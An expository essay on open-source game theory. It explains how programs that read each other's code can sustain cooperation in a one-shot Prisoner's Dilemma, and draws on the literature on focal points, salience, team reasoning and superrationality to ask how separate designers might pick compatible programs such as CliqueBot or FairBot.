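# Focal Points, Salience and Simplicity as Guides to Choosing Cooperative Programs

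## Programs that read each other's code, and why their designers must choose alike

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program reads the other's source code and then picks its player's action. Game theorists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, lately under the name open-source game theory. They are mainly interested in stable cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, which ordinary game theory rules out. Many programs support this outcome, but they do not all cooperate with one another. Two designers (the people, firms or AI systems that choose which program to submit) may both hope to cooperate but write their programs separately and end in mutual defection because the programs are incompatible. How designers might choose compatible programs without talking is a problem of equilibrium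 selection, since the theory identifies which pairs of programs are stable but not which pair the designers will choose.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, had internet software in mind, such as the proxies that bid for users on eBay. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, apply the model to AI agents and their designers, to smart contracts, and to human institutions whose rules are open to inspection.

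### The game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs here come from *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

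Defecting gives a player 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Players who care only about their own payoff therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Other papers use different payoffs. For example, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which studies language models that write the programs, gives a lone defector 5. Most results depend only on the order of the four payoffs.

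Now let the players submit programs. Write A(B) for the action that program A picks after reading program B. If the designers submit A and B, the actions are A(B) and B(A), and the table turns them into payoffs. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither designer gains by replacing theirs alone. In symbols, with u₁ for player 1's payoff, the pair (A, B) must satisfy

u₁(A(B), B(A)) ≥ u₁(A′(B), B(A′)) for every program A′,

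and the same must hold for player 2. The definition is Tennenholtz's, and Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use it unchanged. It is the ordinary Nash equilibrium applied to the choice of programs. What differs from the original game is the second term, B(A′). A designer who switches from A to A′ changes the text that B reads, and so may change what B does. In the original game a switch to defection leaves the other player's action where it was.

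Every program has to produce an action, or the payoffs are undefined. Tennenholtz restricts designers to a language without loops, in which all programs halt. Oesterheld also allows a rule under which a program that runs forever counts as defecting.

### Six programs

Most of the discussion is about six programs. In the pseudocode, X is the opponent's source code, C and D stand for cooperate and defect, and PA and PA+1 are systems of axioms for arithmetic.

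```
CooperateBot(X):
    return C

DefectBot(X):
    return D

CliqueBot(X):
    if X is identical to CliqueBot's own text: return C
    otherwise: return D

FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C": return C
    otherwise: return D

PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D": return C
    otherwise: return D

GroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability ε: return C
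    otherwise: run X on GroundedFairBot and return the result
```

The names of the first five come from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). The FairBot program comes from earlier, unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev, and some papers call it DUPOC or DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium because neither designer can gain by switching to another program. If both designers submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each designer gets 3. If one designer submits any other text, the remaining CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects. The designer who switched then gets at most 1 instead of 3.

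Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, because no program a designer submits can change what DefectBot does. Letting programs read each other's source code adds cooperative equilibria to the game but doesn't remove the one where both defect.

CliqueBot is also unexploitable, which is Barasz and colleagues' term for a program that never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. CooperateBot lacks this property. FairBot has it as long as PA proves only true statements, because FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates too.

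### How a program can refer to its own text

CliqueBot compares its input with its own source code, but it cannot store a complete copy of that code, because it would then have to be longer than itself. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) solves this with a program made of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that its input consists of the quoted words followed by the same words in quotation marks. Only the program's own text passes this check. The quotation does not need to contain a further quotation, because the program can rebuild its full text from the quoted part.

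Howard wrote this both as a paragraph of English and as a working program in BASIC. The BASIC version has 37 lines: eighteen instructions, the same eighteen stored as data, and an END statement.

A quine is a program that reproduces its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can obtain its own code and use it in any computable way, and the diagonal lemma is the counterpart for formulas of arithmetic. Most papers, including Oesterheld's, skip the quine construction and give each program access to its own source.

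### Proof and simulation

FairBot, PrudentBot and grounded FairBot choose their moves based on what the opponent does, not by comparing texts. FairBot and PrudentBot determine what the opponent does by proof, and grounded FairBot does so by simulation.

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules in which a program can search for proofs. The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic, or PA, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA can express statements about what a program outputs, and even statements about what PA itself proves. Logicians write □P, "box P", for the statement that a proof of P exists in the system. This is a different statement from P. One would like to be able to pass from □P to P, and if the system proves only truths the step is always safe. The system cannot prove that it is always safe, though, and Löb's theorem, which dates from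 1955, says exactly how far it can go:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. For example, if PA could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable, which means it cannot prove its own consistency.

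PrudentBot needs a second proof system, PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. When its opponent is FairBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. This requires proving that PA contains no proof of the false statement "DefectBot cooperates", which PA+1 can do but PA cannot. PrudentBot includes this test because FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, and so gets 3 when it could have got 4 by defecting.

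Löb's theorem also implies that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, even though the search for a proof of cooperation seems circular.

As written, the FairBot pseudocode is not quite a program, because its search through all possible proofs never ends if no proof exists. A version that can run has a proof budget k, which means it searches only proofs of length at most k and defects if it finds none. Duclaux and colleagues write □ₖP for "P has a proof of length at most k".

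A program could simply simulate its opponent and copy what it does, but if both programs do this, they simulate each other forever and neither returns an answer. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) introduces Grounded FairBot, which avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying the result. When two Grounded FairBots meet, each level of simulation ends the chain with probability ε, so the chain stops after 1/ε levels on average, and each level above then copies the cooperation from the level below.

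However, grounded FairBot is exploitable. A designer who submits DefectBot against it gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε. This is no better than the 3 from cooperating if ε is at most 2/3, which is the limit in Oesterheld's equilibrium result. If ε is 0.01, DefectBot earns an average of 1.03.

### From McAfee to Tennenholtz

Several people found CliqueBot independently. R. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 article, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Howard learned of the article when his own paper was about to be printed, and added a note about it. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that McAfee used the language of recursion theory; Howard used BASIC. Howard took the idea from the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their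 own code numbers written on their foreheads, though Binmore thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational. Ariel Rubinstein discussed games between such programs in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, and Tennenholtz's 2004 paper named the equilibrium.

Tennenholtz also showed that, in any game with any number of players, program equilibria can reach exactly those payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them, on average, by choosing actions independently and perhaps at random. They are individually rational if each player gets at least the lowest amount the others could hold that player to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this amount is 1, because the worst a player can do to the other is defect, and the other can then get 1 by defecting too.

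The proof extends CliqueBot. All players submit the same text, which lists a target action for each player and a punishment for each. If the texts are all identical, everyone plays their target action. If one player's text differs, the others carry out the punishment for that player, which holds the player's payoff to the minimum.

So equal shares are only one of many possible outcomes. If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time, player 1 averages 1.5 and player 2 averages 3.5. Both averages exceed 1, so some pair of programs sustains this unequal split in equilibrium. Stability alone gives designers no reason to prefer a program that aims for 3 each, or to prefer one way of writing that program over another.

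### The matching problem

CliqueBot and Tennenholtz's general construction both require the programs' texts to match exactly. Howard already noted that adding spaces to a line of the BASIC program, and changing the stored copy to match, produces a new self-recognising program that defects against the old one. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview, Oesterheld describes two designers who have the same idea but whose programs defect against each other, because one writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if they are different, defect, else cooperate".

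The number of such variants is unlimited, since one can always add another space. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of them to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Suppose ten programs each play one another once, so that each plays nine games. If all ten are the same CliqueBot, each earns 27. If five have one spelling and five another, each earns 12 from its own kind and 5 from the rest, for a total of 17. If all ten spellings differ, each earns 9, the same as in a group of ten DefectBots.

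If two designers each pick at random from M spellings, they match with probability 1/M, and each expects 1 + 2/M points. That is 2 points with two spellings and 1.02 with a hundred.

If the designers can talk beforehand, Oesterheld says in the interview, they can easily solve the problem by having one send the other a program and ask for the same one back. Matching programs is much harder when the designers write at different times, or when the programs do more than play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for this game, which lets the rest of the code vary but still requires identical subroutines. A designer could also give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents. LaVictoire and colleagues object that any two programs would then cooperate only if their designers had explicitly anticipated each other, which is hard for designers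 working separately.

Programs that respond to behaviour require less agreement between their designers. Two FairBots can cooperate even if their code differs or is written in different programming languages. But the designers still have to pick from the same family, because FairBot and CliqueBot defect against each other. Some behaviour-based programs are also incompatible as first written. PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and no such proof can exist for grounded FairBot, which sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. To make the two compatible, Oesterheld had to loosen PrudentBot's test to require only a proof that the opponent defects with a probability above some threshold, which can be no more than 1 − ε. A designer who sets that threshold without knowing the other designer's ε may set it too high.

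Designers need a reason to expect a match that does not depend on an earlier conversation. Salience might supply one if a program stands out so plainly that each designer expects the other to pick it; such an option is called a focal point. Simplicity is a more exact version of the same idea. One program may be the shortest of all those that cooperate conditionally, and both designers could look for it, provided they measure length in the same language. Designers might also match because they reason alike. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, and so should both cooperate; Douglas Hofstadter later called this superrationality. Howard offered the self-recognising program as a model of Rapoport's argument, with identical code in place of identical reasoning. The players in that model have the same text from the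 start, whereas designers working apart would have to arrive at it by reasoning.

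## What makes an option a focal point, and whether reason supports choosing it

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea of a focal point with the example of a man who loses his wife in a department store. The couple had never agreed where to meet if they got separated. Each wants to go wherever the other will go, so each has to predict what the other will predict, and so on without end. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other is sure of it.

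Choosing among spellings of CliqueBot is a game of the same kind. Each designer gets 3 if their texts match and 1 if they don't, and neither cares which spelling they match on. Game theorists call this a pure coordination game.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) tried such games on what he called an "unscientific sample" of people. When they had to match a partner on heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When 41 people had to tick the same one of sixteen squares, 24 ticked the top left. Two people from that group would both have ticked that corner about a third of the time, while two people guessing at random would tick the same square one time in sixteen. Controlled experiments later confirmed that people can coordinate in this way.

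Schelling thought uniqueness was just as important as prominence. Houses may stand out more than anything else on a map, but if there are three, two people who each head for a house have only a one-in-three chance of meeting. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

Uniqueness can also help when there are infinitely many options. Schelling asked people to write down any positive number, and the answers varied widely. When they had to match each other's answers, two-fifths wrote 1. Janssen's survey of the theory, *Focal Points* (1997), quotes Schelling's explanation that no number is everyone's favourite, but there is a smallest one.

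What stands out also depends on who is looking. Schelling remarks that only people versed in mathematics would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular area. A focal point can also lead both sides to an outcome that favours one of them. If two parachutists who dislike walking must meet, and their map shows one obvious place, the one who landed farther from it has to walk farther, because neither can propose another place without communication.

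### Lewis on salience

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis took up Schelling's findings and supplied the word "salience". For Lewis, a salient option is unique in some way that the players will notice, expect each other to notice, and so on. It does not have to be good, and could even be uniquely bad.

Lewis did not think that salience alone gives a rational player a reason to act. He suggested that people tend to choose the salient option when they have no stronger ground for choosing, and that they expect others to do the same. Gilbert (1989), in *Rationality and Salience*, points out that if each player believes the others have this tendency, each has a good reason to choose the salient option, even if nobody actually has the tendency.

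Lewis also described how such expectations can build on a public fact. Schönherr (2021), in *Salience reasoning in coordination games*, illustrates the reasoning with two friends who have always had lunch together at McDonald's and now have to choose between McDonald's and Wendy's without talking:

1. Both know where they went before, and each can use this to predict where the other will go.
2. Each knows that the other reasons in the same way, and so makes the same prediction.
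3. Both therefore expect to meet at McDonald's, and each knows that the other expects it.
4. That shared expectation gives each a reason to go there.

Schönherr thinks the second step undermines the first. If I know that you are predicting my choice, then your choice depends on your prediction, and the old habit is no longer my evidence for what you will do. He compares this to learning that a red-looking chair stands under a red light, so that its looking red is no longer evidence that it is red. He proposes predicting from the habit first, while suspending judgement about what the other person predicts. On this view, designers could still use a precedent, but only if they did not model each other's reasoning when they first relied on it.

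### Gauthier's two trains

The philosopher David Gauthier tried in 1975 to show that ordinary utility maximisers would choose the salient option. In his example, set in 1910, a friend has agreed to meet a traveller's train from Leicester to London. They realise too late that two trains arrive at the same minute, one at St Pancras and one at Marylebone. Each gets 5 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Neither prefers either station, but both know that more passengers use the St Pancras line, which makes St Pancras salient.

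Gauthier held that the passenger numbers cannot be a reason in themselves, since they leave the payoffs unchanged. But the players can describe their choice as one between seeking the salient station and ignoring salience to pick at random. If both seek it, they get 5 each. If either picks at random, they meet half the time and get 2.5 each on average. Gauthier then applied his Principle of Coordination, by which each player should do their part in an equilibrium that is better for everyone than all the others. So both should go to St Pancras.

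Janssen, following Gilbert, notes that a player who can think of seeking the salient station can also think of seeking the other one. Adding this option gives the following payoffs.

| | Seek the salient station | Pick at random | Seek the other station |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seek the salient station** | 5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 0 |
| **Pick at random** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Seek the other station** | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 5, 5 |

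There are again two equally good equilibria, and the Principle of Coordination does not determine which to choose. This problem is worst with two options. With m options, players who both avoid the salient one and pick at random from the rest match with probability 1/(m − 1). A match is certain when m is 2, but has only about a 5% chance when m is 20.

### Gilbert's objection

Gilbert's more general objection applies to any number of options. Suppose a kidnapper puts Sally and Joe in separate cells, each with a board of four coloured buttons. They go free if they press the same colour, and die otherwise. They both then hear on the radio that the President is having a birthday party at which everything will be red. Red is now salient for both of them, and each knows it.

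Sally should press red if Joe does. To find out whether he will, she works through his reasoning and finds that he should press red if she does, so she still can't tell what he will do. Gauthier's new description of the game has the same problem, because Sally has a reason to adopt it only if she expects Joe to adopt it.

The philosopher Jane Heal had argued that choosing the salient option is rational because it is the only, or the most reliable, way to coordinate. Gilbert replies that pressing blue would work just as well if both prisoners did it. Salience can even count against an option. If the radio had announced that both prisoners had a phobia of red and would avoid it at any cost, red would have stood out more than any other colour, but neither would have had any reason to press it.

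In *Rationality, coordination, and convention* (1990), Gilbert extends the argument to precedent, concluding that even a past success does not guarantee that rational players will repeat it. They may need something like an agreement to form rational expectations of each other.

The argument is convincing for the players it describes, who know only the payoffs, each other's rationality and the fact that red stands out. Gilbert deliberately leaves out any knowledge of how people usually behave. If Sally knew that most people press the salient button, she would have an excellent reason to press it. Designers usually know more than Sally does. They may know what other designers have written before, and whether the obvious choice was common. So Gilbert's argument still allows designers to rely on salience, but only if they have evidence about each other.

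### Team reasoning

The Principle of Coordination has a gap, even when one outcome is plainly the best. Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* gives the example of two football teammates, one about to pass and the other about to run. If both go left, they have a 10% chance of scoring; if both go right, 11%; otherwise none. Game theorists call this a Hi-Lo game. Almost everyone would go right, but both going left is also a Nash equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to go left should go left too.

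Sugden imagines a coach telling both players to go right because that gives the team its best chance. One player objects that going right is good only if the other player does it too, and that the coach hasn't given the other player a reason either. The coach is answering the question "What should we do?", but the player is asking "What should I do, given what my teammate will do?"

Team reasoning is the theory that players can rationally ask, as a coach would, which combination of actions is best for them jointly, and then each do their part. The philosopher David Hodgson made the basic point in 1967, and Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach later developed it. In a game of pure coordination, the best joint plan is usually to look for a clue that both players can find and act on it. Sugden sees the same reasoning in Schelling's example of a separated couple, who may ask themselves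 where they would have agreed to meet.

Schelling defended salience on practical grounds, arguing that a theory of rational play should do at least as well as people do without it. If the two friends follow a theory that ignores the stations' names, they must treat the stations alike and will meet only half the time, while people who follow the obvious clue may meet every time. Sugden adds that the advice to follow salience is good for each person given how others behave, becomes better as more people follow it, and leaves everyone better off if everyone does. Sugden and Zamarron Hernandez (2006), in *Finding the key*, conclude that Schelling had a sound theory of rational coordination, though not the deductive kind that classical game theory requires.

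Much of the disagreement with Gilbert is therefore about what "rational" means. Gilbert asks what players can deduce from common knowledge that each pursues their own preferences, while Schelling and Sugden ask which way of reasoning works. How people actually reason is a separate question. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports one experiment that supported team reasoning and another that supported the view that players predict each other's unreflective inclinations.

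### The chance that both players notice

Bacharach made Gauthier's idea of redescription more precise by asking which descriptions come to a player's mind. Sugden explains the approach with a picture of one circle and nine triangles, in which two players must mark the same object. A player who sees no difference between the triangles cannot decide on a particular one, so the available plans are to pick any object at random, pick any triangle at random, or choose the circle. If both players follow the same plan, they match with probability 1/10, 1/9 or 1 respectively. The players therefore face a Hi-Lo game in which the circle is the best option.

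A distinguishing feature helps only if both players notice it. Bacharach called the probability that a player thinks of a feature its availability. Suppose that one of m options is odd in some way, that the rest look alike, and that each player notices the odd one with probability v. A player who has noticed it can name it. The other player notices it too with probability v and names it, and otherwise picks blindly and hits on it with probability 1/m. So naming the odd option matches with probability

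v + (1 − v)/m,

compared with 1/m for a blind pick. With 20 options and v = 0.6, this is 0.62 against 0.05. For designers who get 3 for matching programs and 1 otherwise, the expected payoffs are 2.24 and 1.10.

These figures are for a player who has already noticed the odd option. Before either player has looked, the chance that both will notice it is 0.36 if they notice independently. Including lucky matches, their chance of choosing the same option is 0.39. It rises to 0.62 if they always notice the same things. So two designers do better if they have similar habits of attention, even if neither is especially observant.

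A feature that is easier to see can also be the better guide. In an example that Janssen takes from Bacharach, two players must choose the same one of ten wooden blocks. Everyone sees that two are yellow and eight are red. One of the red blocks has a wavy grain, which a player notices with probability v. Choosing the wavy block works only if the other player noticed the grain too. If both choose a yellow block instead, they match half the time. So although the wavy block is unique, it is the better choice only if v is above 1/2.

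In *A Theory of Focal Points*, Sugden (1995) starts from a more general setting, in which a random process attaches labels to the options and gives each player a private description of the game. Players choose by following rules about the labels, such as "take the option labelled red", and Sugden asks which rules would be best for them collectively. Janssen notes that even the best rules may fail to coordinate the two players, depending on how closely their labels correspond.

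### Players without shared labels

In 1990, Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller studied the extreme case, in which the players have no labels in common. If the option I call "the first" could be anywhere on your list, no rule we could both adopt beforehand will single it out. We have to treat all m options alike, so our first choices match with probability 1/m.

Repeated play can make an option stand out. If both players pick at random from m options, they first match after m rounds on average. They can then repeat the choices that worked, because their shared history has given those choices a label. Janssen describes a weakness in this argument, which he and Sanjeev Goyal had pointed out in 1996. With two options, the players could also coordinate by both switching after a success, so repeating is not the only good plan. The successful choice does stand out when there are three options, because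 switching no longer leads to a single alternative.

Designers who each submit one program for a single game have no earlier rounds to learn from. One program can stand out from the others only because of something the designers already share, such as a programming language or a literature in which programs have names. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, describe this shared background mathematically. The players' way of looking at a game, called a frame, determines which options remain interchangeable. A focal point must treat interchangeable options alike, and the players select it by a general norm that was not made for that game.

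### Focal points among programs

Designers can choose from an unlimited number of programs, so the term (1 − v)/m in the matching formula shrinks towards zero. Designers who need identical program texts must therefore rely almost entirely on noticing the same program.

They may not even sort the programs in the same way. A logician may think first of programs that search for proofs, while a software engineer may think of programs that compare files. To the engineer, FairBot and PrudentBot might belong to the same unfamiliar group, like two triangles in Bacharach's picture.

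Even designers who know the same programs could disagree about which one is special. The obvious candidates are the shortest, the oldest, the most cited and the safest. Which program is shortest depends on the programming language. The oldest could be the one in McAfee's unpublished article of 1984 or the one that Howard printed in 1988. The most cited program can change over time. If "safe" means unexploitable, then CliqueBot, FairBot and PrudentBot are all safe, so safety doesn't single out one program, just as "the house" doesn't single out one place on a map with three houses.

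Suppose these four descriptions lead to four incompatible programs. If designers are equally likely to follow each description, two designers match with probability 4 × (1/4)², or 0.25, and each expects 1.5 points. If 70% follow one description and 10% follow each of the others, they match with probability 0.52 and each expects 2.04 points. A moderately popular convention is therefore well worth following, but still fails almost half the time. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, note that a unique focal point is guaranteed only under the strong assumptions that players rank options by salience in the same way and break ties by the same conventions.

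Programs that respond to behaviour need not be identical, and in 2014 participants in an online tournament discussed whether this was enough to produce a focal point. The programs in the tournament played a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for 100 rounds and could simulate each other before each move. One entrant, V_V, wrote that when programs merely read each other's code there did not seem to be "any 'natural' clique to pick as a Schelling point" (another name for a focal point). V_V thought there did seem to be one when programs could simulate each other.

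Another commenter replied with a pair of programs in a very unequal equilibrium. ExtortionBot defects for 80 rounds, and cooperates for the last 20 only if its opponent cooperated throughout the first 80. Against it, WeakBot cooperates for the first 80 rounds and defects for the last 20. ExtortionBot scores 400 and WeakBot 100, and neither designer can gain by changing only their own program. V_V answered that the players were in a symmetric bargaining problem, for which the standard solutions are efficient and treat both sides equally. The other commenter agreed that many equal and efficient equilibria exist, but thought they all relied on the principle of punishing past defections and any future defections that a simulation reveals.

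Symmetry is a plausible focal point here, since a designer who can't tell which side will be the extortionist has no obvious reason to submit WeakBot. But a designer may still hope for the larger share. Two ExtortionBots would defect against each other in every round and score 100 each, instead of the 300 each they would get from steady cooperation. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) calls this kind of failure miscoordination, in which each player follows part of some efficient equilibrium but the parts are incompatible.

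A separate forum discussion dealt with programs that use proofs to agree on how to divide a gain. Each program searches a list of possible deals for one that both will accept, and the two can fail to agree if their lists are in different orders. One participant suggested that the programs tell each other beforehand which deals they consider fair. Another wanted as little prior coordination as possible. Someone then asked what harm prior coordination would do, since the programs already had to agree in advance to follow the same protocol. A commenter replied that all the coordinating information should be "in the environment independent of the particular agents", with focal points as an example and two FairBots written in different programming languages as the model. This commenter would accept a natural ordering of the payoffs as part of the environment, but not knowledge of everything the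 other side considers fair, which looked like an unlimited exchange of information in advance.

Participants also considered doing without a single focal point. Each program could draw orderings at random from its own list of plausible ones until both used the same ordering. If the two lists overlap, the chance that the programs still haven't matched falls exponentially with the number of attempts, though slowly. Random draws still require some common ground. As one participant observed, players who use dice have to agree on how to interpret them.

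## Reasoning that other designers think as you do

Focal points depend on a clue that both players notice. The superrational argument does without one. It relies only on the two players being in the same position and reasoning equally well, and its conclusion is that both should cooperate even in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Howard sets it out roughly as follows, here with the payoffs used above:

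1. Each player is fully rational and knows all the facts of the game, including that the other player is rational too.
2. The game looks the same from either side, so both face the same question.
3. Two good students given the same sum will get the same answer. So whatever one player finally decides, the other will decide too.
4. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1.
5. Each player should therefore cooperate.

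Howard found the argument in a 1966 book by Rapoport, who did not press it strongly and later supported a different solution. The best-known defence is by Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, a collection that includes a *Scientific American* column of June 1983. Hofstadter imagines someone who has divided 507 by 13 and got 49, and who has a pile of envelopes containing other people's answers to the same sum. After finding the mistake and correcting the answer to 39, this person now expects the envelopes to contain 39 too, although their contents have not changed. Similarly, a player who is persuaded to cooperate should expect equally good reasoners to have been persuaded too, even if their answers are already sealed in envelopes.

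Hofstadter calls players superrational if they are rational, rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on this, and so on. Such players gain nothing by randomising, because if both cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 2p points, which is highest when p is 1.

### Hofstadter's trial

Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone. Each choice was played against the other nineteen. Two cooperators got $3 each, and two defectors got $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

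Fourteen people defected and six cooperated, so each defector received $43 and each cooperator $15. Two respondents picked at random would have made the same choice only 56% of the time.

One defector, Sidney Nagel, had wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, because "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". Another, Scott Buresh, came closer to Hofstadter's reasoning. He felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that the others were similar, and so predicted that about a third of them would cooperate. He then worked out that his best reply was to defect. Hofstadter objects that the others could do the same calculation.

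The cooperators Hofstadter quotes had other reasons. Chris Morgan tossed a coin, and Charles Brenner did not want to be on record as a defector in an international journal.

We can learn little from the trial about whether the argument is valid for people who meet its conditions. Hofstadter's letter described the recipients as "about equally bright" but did not tell them that everyone would decide by reason alone, which he later wished it had. The trial does show how hard the conditions are to meet, even among clever people who share a friend and have all read the same letter.

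### Opponents who reason differently

The economist Ken Binmore thinks a theory of rational play should not assume that opponents reason as the player does. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, Binmore compares players who make this assumption to a bridge expert who keeps losing, blames bad luck, and says the play would have won if the opponents had played correctly too. Binmore thinks rational players must also be able to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In a review of Robert Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Binmore calls Rapoport's argument the "Symmetry Fallacy".

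A little doubt about the others can be enough to undo cooperation. Hofstadter describes a dilemma invented by his friend, the mathematician Bob Wolf. Twenty people each have a button, and anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. If each of the other nineteen independently holds back with probability q, holding back earns $1,000 × q¹⁹ on average, which is more than $100 only if q is above about 0.89. Hofstadter would hold back without hesitation, while Wolf would push even if the other nineteen were logicians. Hofstadter also saw that good reasoners could make matters worse, because each would realise that the others had noticed the same small doubt.

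### Whether a correlated choice is a reason

Two players may be so alike that one player's choice is good evidence of the other's. Philosophers disagree about whether this evidence is a reason to cooperate.

According to causal decision theory, a player should choose the action with the best effects, and Nagel reasoned this way. If the other player will cooperate with probability p, cooperating earns 3p points on average and defecting earns 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 point, whatever p is.

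According to evidential decision theory, a player should choose the action that would be the best news. Suppose the other player will make the same choice with probability r, whether that choice is to cooperate or to defect. Cooperating is then worth 3r and defecting r + 4(1 − r), or 4 − 3r, so cooperating is better if r is above 2/3. Superrationality is the case in which r is 1. With Hofstadter's payoffs the threshold is 5/7, or about 71%.

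The disagreement is about whether p may depend on the player's own choice when that choice does not influence the other player. Howard mentions the philosopher A. J. Ayer's example of a Calvinist who abstains from sin in order to have been saved. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) credit Steven Brams and David Lewis with pointing out in the 1970s that a Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar opponent closely resembles Newcomb's problem, the standard test case for the two theories. In that problem, a predictor has put a million in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone and leave a smaller, visible sum.

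Program designers can avoid much of this dispute. If the other designer has submitted CliqueBot, then submitting CliqueBot too causes the other program to cooperate, because that program reads its opponent's text. A causal decision theorist has no objection to this. But neither designer's choice affects which program the other submits, so each still has to predict it.

### Two equally good CliqueBots

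A superrational designer assumes that both designers will submit the same program, so judges each program only by how well it does against a copy of itself. DefectBot scores 1 and is ruled out, while CooperateBot, CliqueBot, FairBot and PrudentBot all score 3. CooperateBot passes because the designer never considers an opponent who chooses differently. Binmore's objection is a good reason to reject this reasoning.

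Oesterheld's AXRP interview contains two wordings of CliqueBot. Here, CliqueBot A is the one that tests whether the programs are equal, and CliqueBot B is the one that tests whether they are different.

| | CliqueBot A | CliqueBot B |
|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot A** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot B** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both designers submit A, neither could do better, and the same is true of B. Swapping the names A and B leaves the table unchanged, so any argument for A based on the payoffs works equally well for B. The comparison with arithmetic fails here because there is more than one right answer. Two good students who divide 507 by 13 will both write 39, but if asked to name a number that divides 507, one may write 3 and the other 13.

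Without some further clue, the designers can only toss a coin. Hofstadter accepts this kind of answer in another puzzle, the Platonia Dilemma, in which twenty people can each claim a billion dollars by replying, but nobody gets anything unless exactly one person replies. Superrational players do best if each replies with probability 1/20. Exactly one of them then replies about 38% of the time.

Identical reasoning can even prevent cooperation. Howard describes two programs, P and Q, that recognise and cooperate with each other but do not recognise themselves. If one designer submits P and the other submits Q, they are in equilibrium and get 3 each. Two designers who were certain to make the same choice between P and Q could never reach that equilibrium, and would get 1 each.

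### Why doubt favours tolerant programs

A tie does no harm if the tied programs cooperate with each other. FairBot and PrudentBot each get 3 against a copy of itself and 3 against each other, so it doesn't matter if one designer submits FairBot and the other PrudentBot. Two FairBots with different code also get 3 each, as long as both can find the proofs they need.

So superrational designers can choose between the CliqueBot and FairBot families, even though they have no basis for picking a particular spelling of CliqueBot. If both pick a CliqueBot at random from ten spellings, each expects 1.2 points. If both pick any FairBot, each expects 3.

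The same holds for designers who are unsure how the other will reason. Suppose the other designer will submit some version of FairBot with probability q and otherwise one of M equally likely spellings of CliqueBot. Submitting FairBot is worth 1 + 2q, and submitting a particular CliqueBot is worth 1 + 2(1 − q)/M. FairBot is better if q is above 1/(M + 1). With ten spellings, a designer should prefer FairBot if there is more than a 9% chance that the other will choose it too. CliqueBot is the better choice only if designers have some way to agree on its spelling, or hardly ever think of FairBot.

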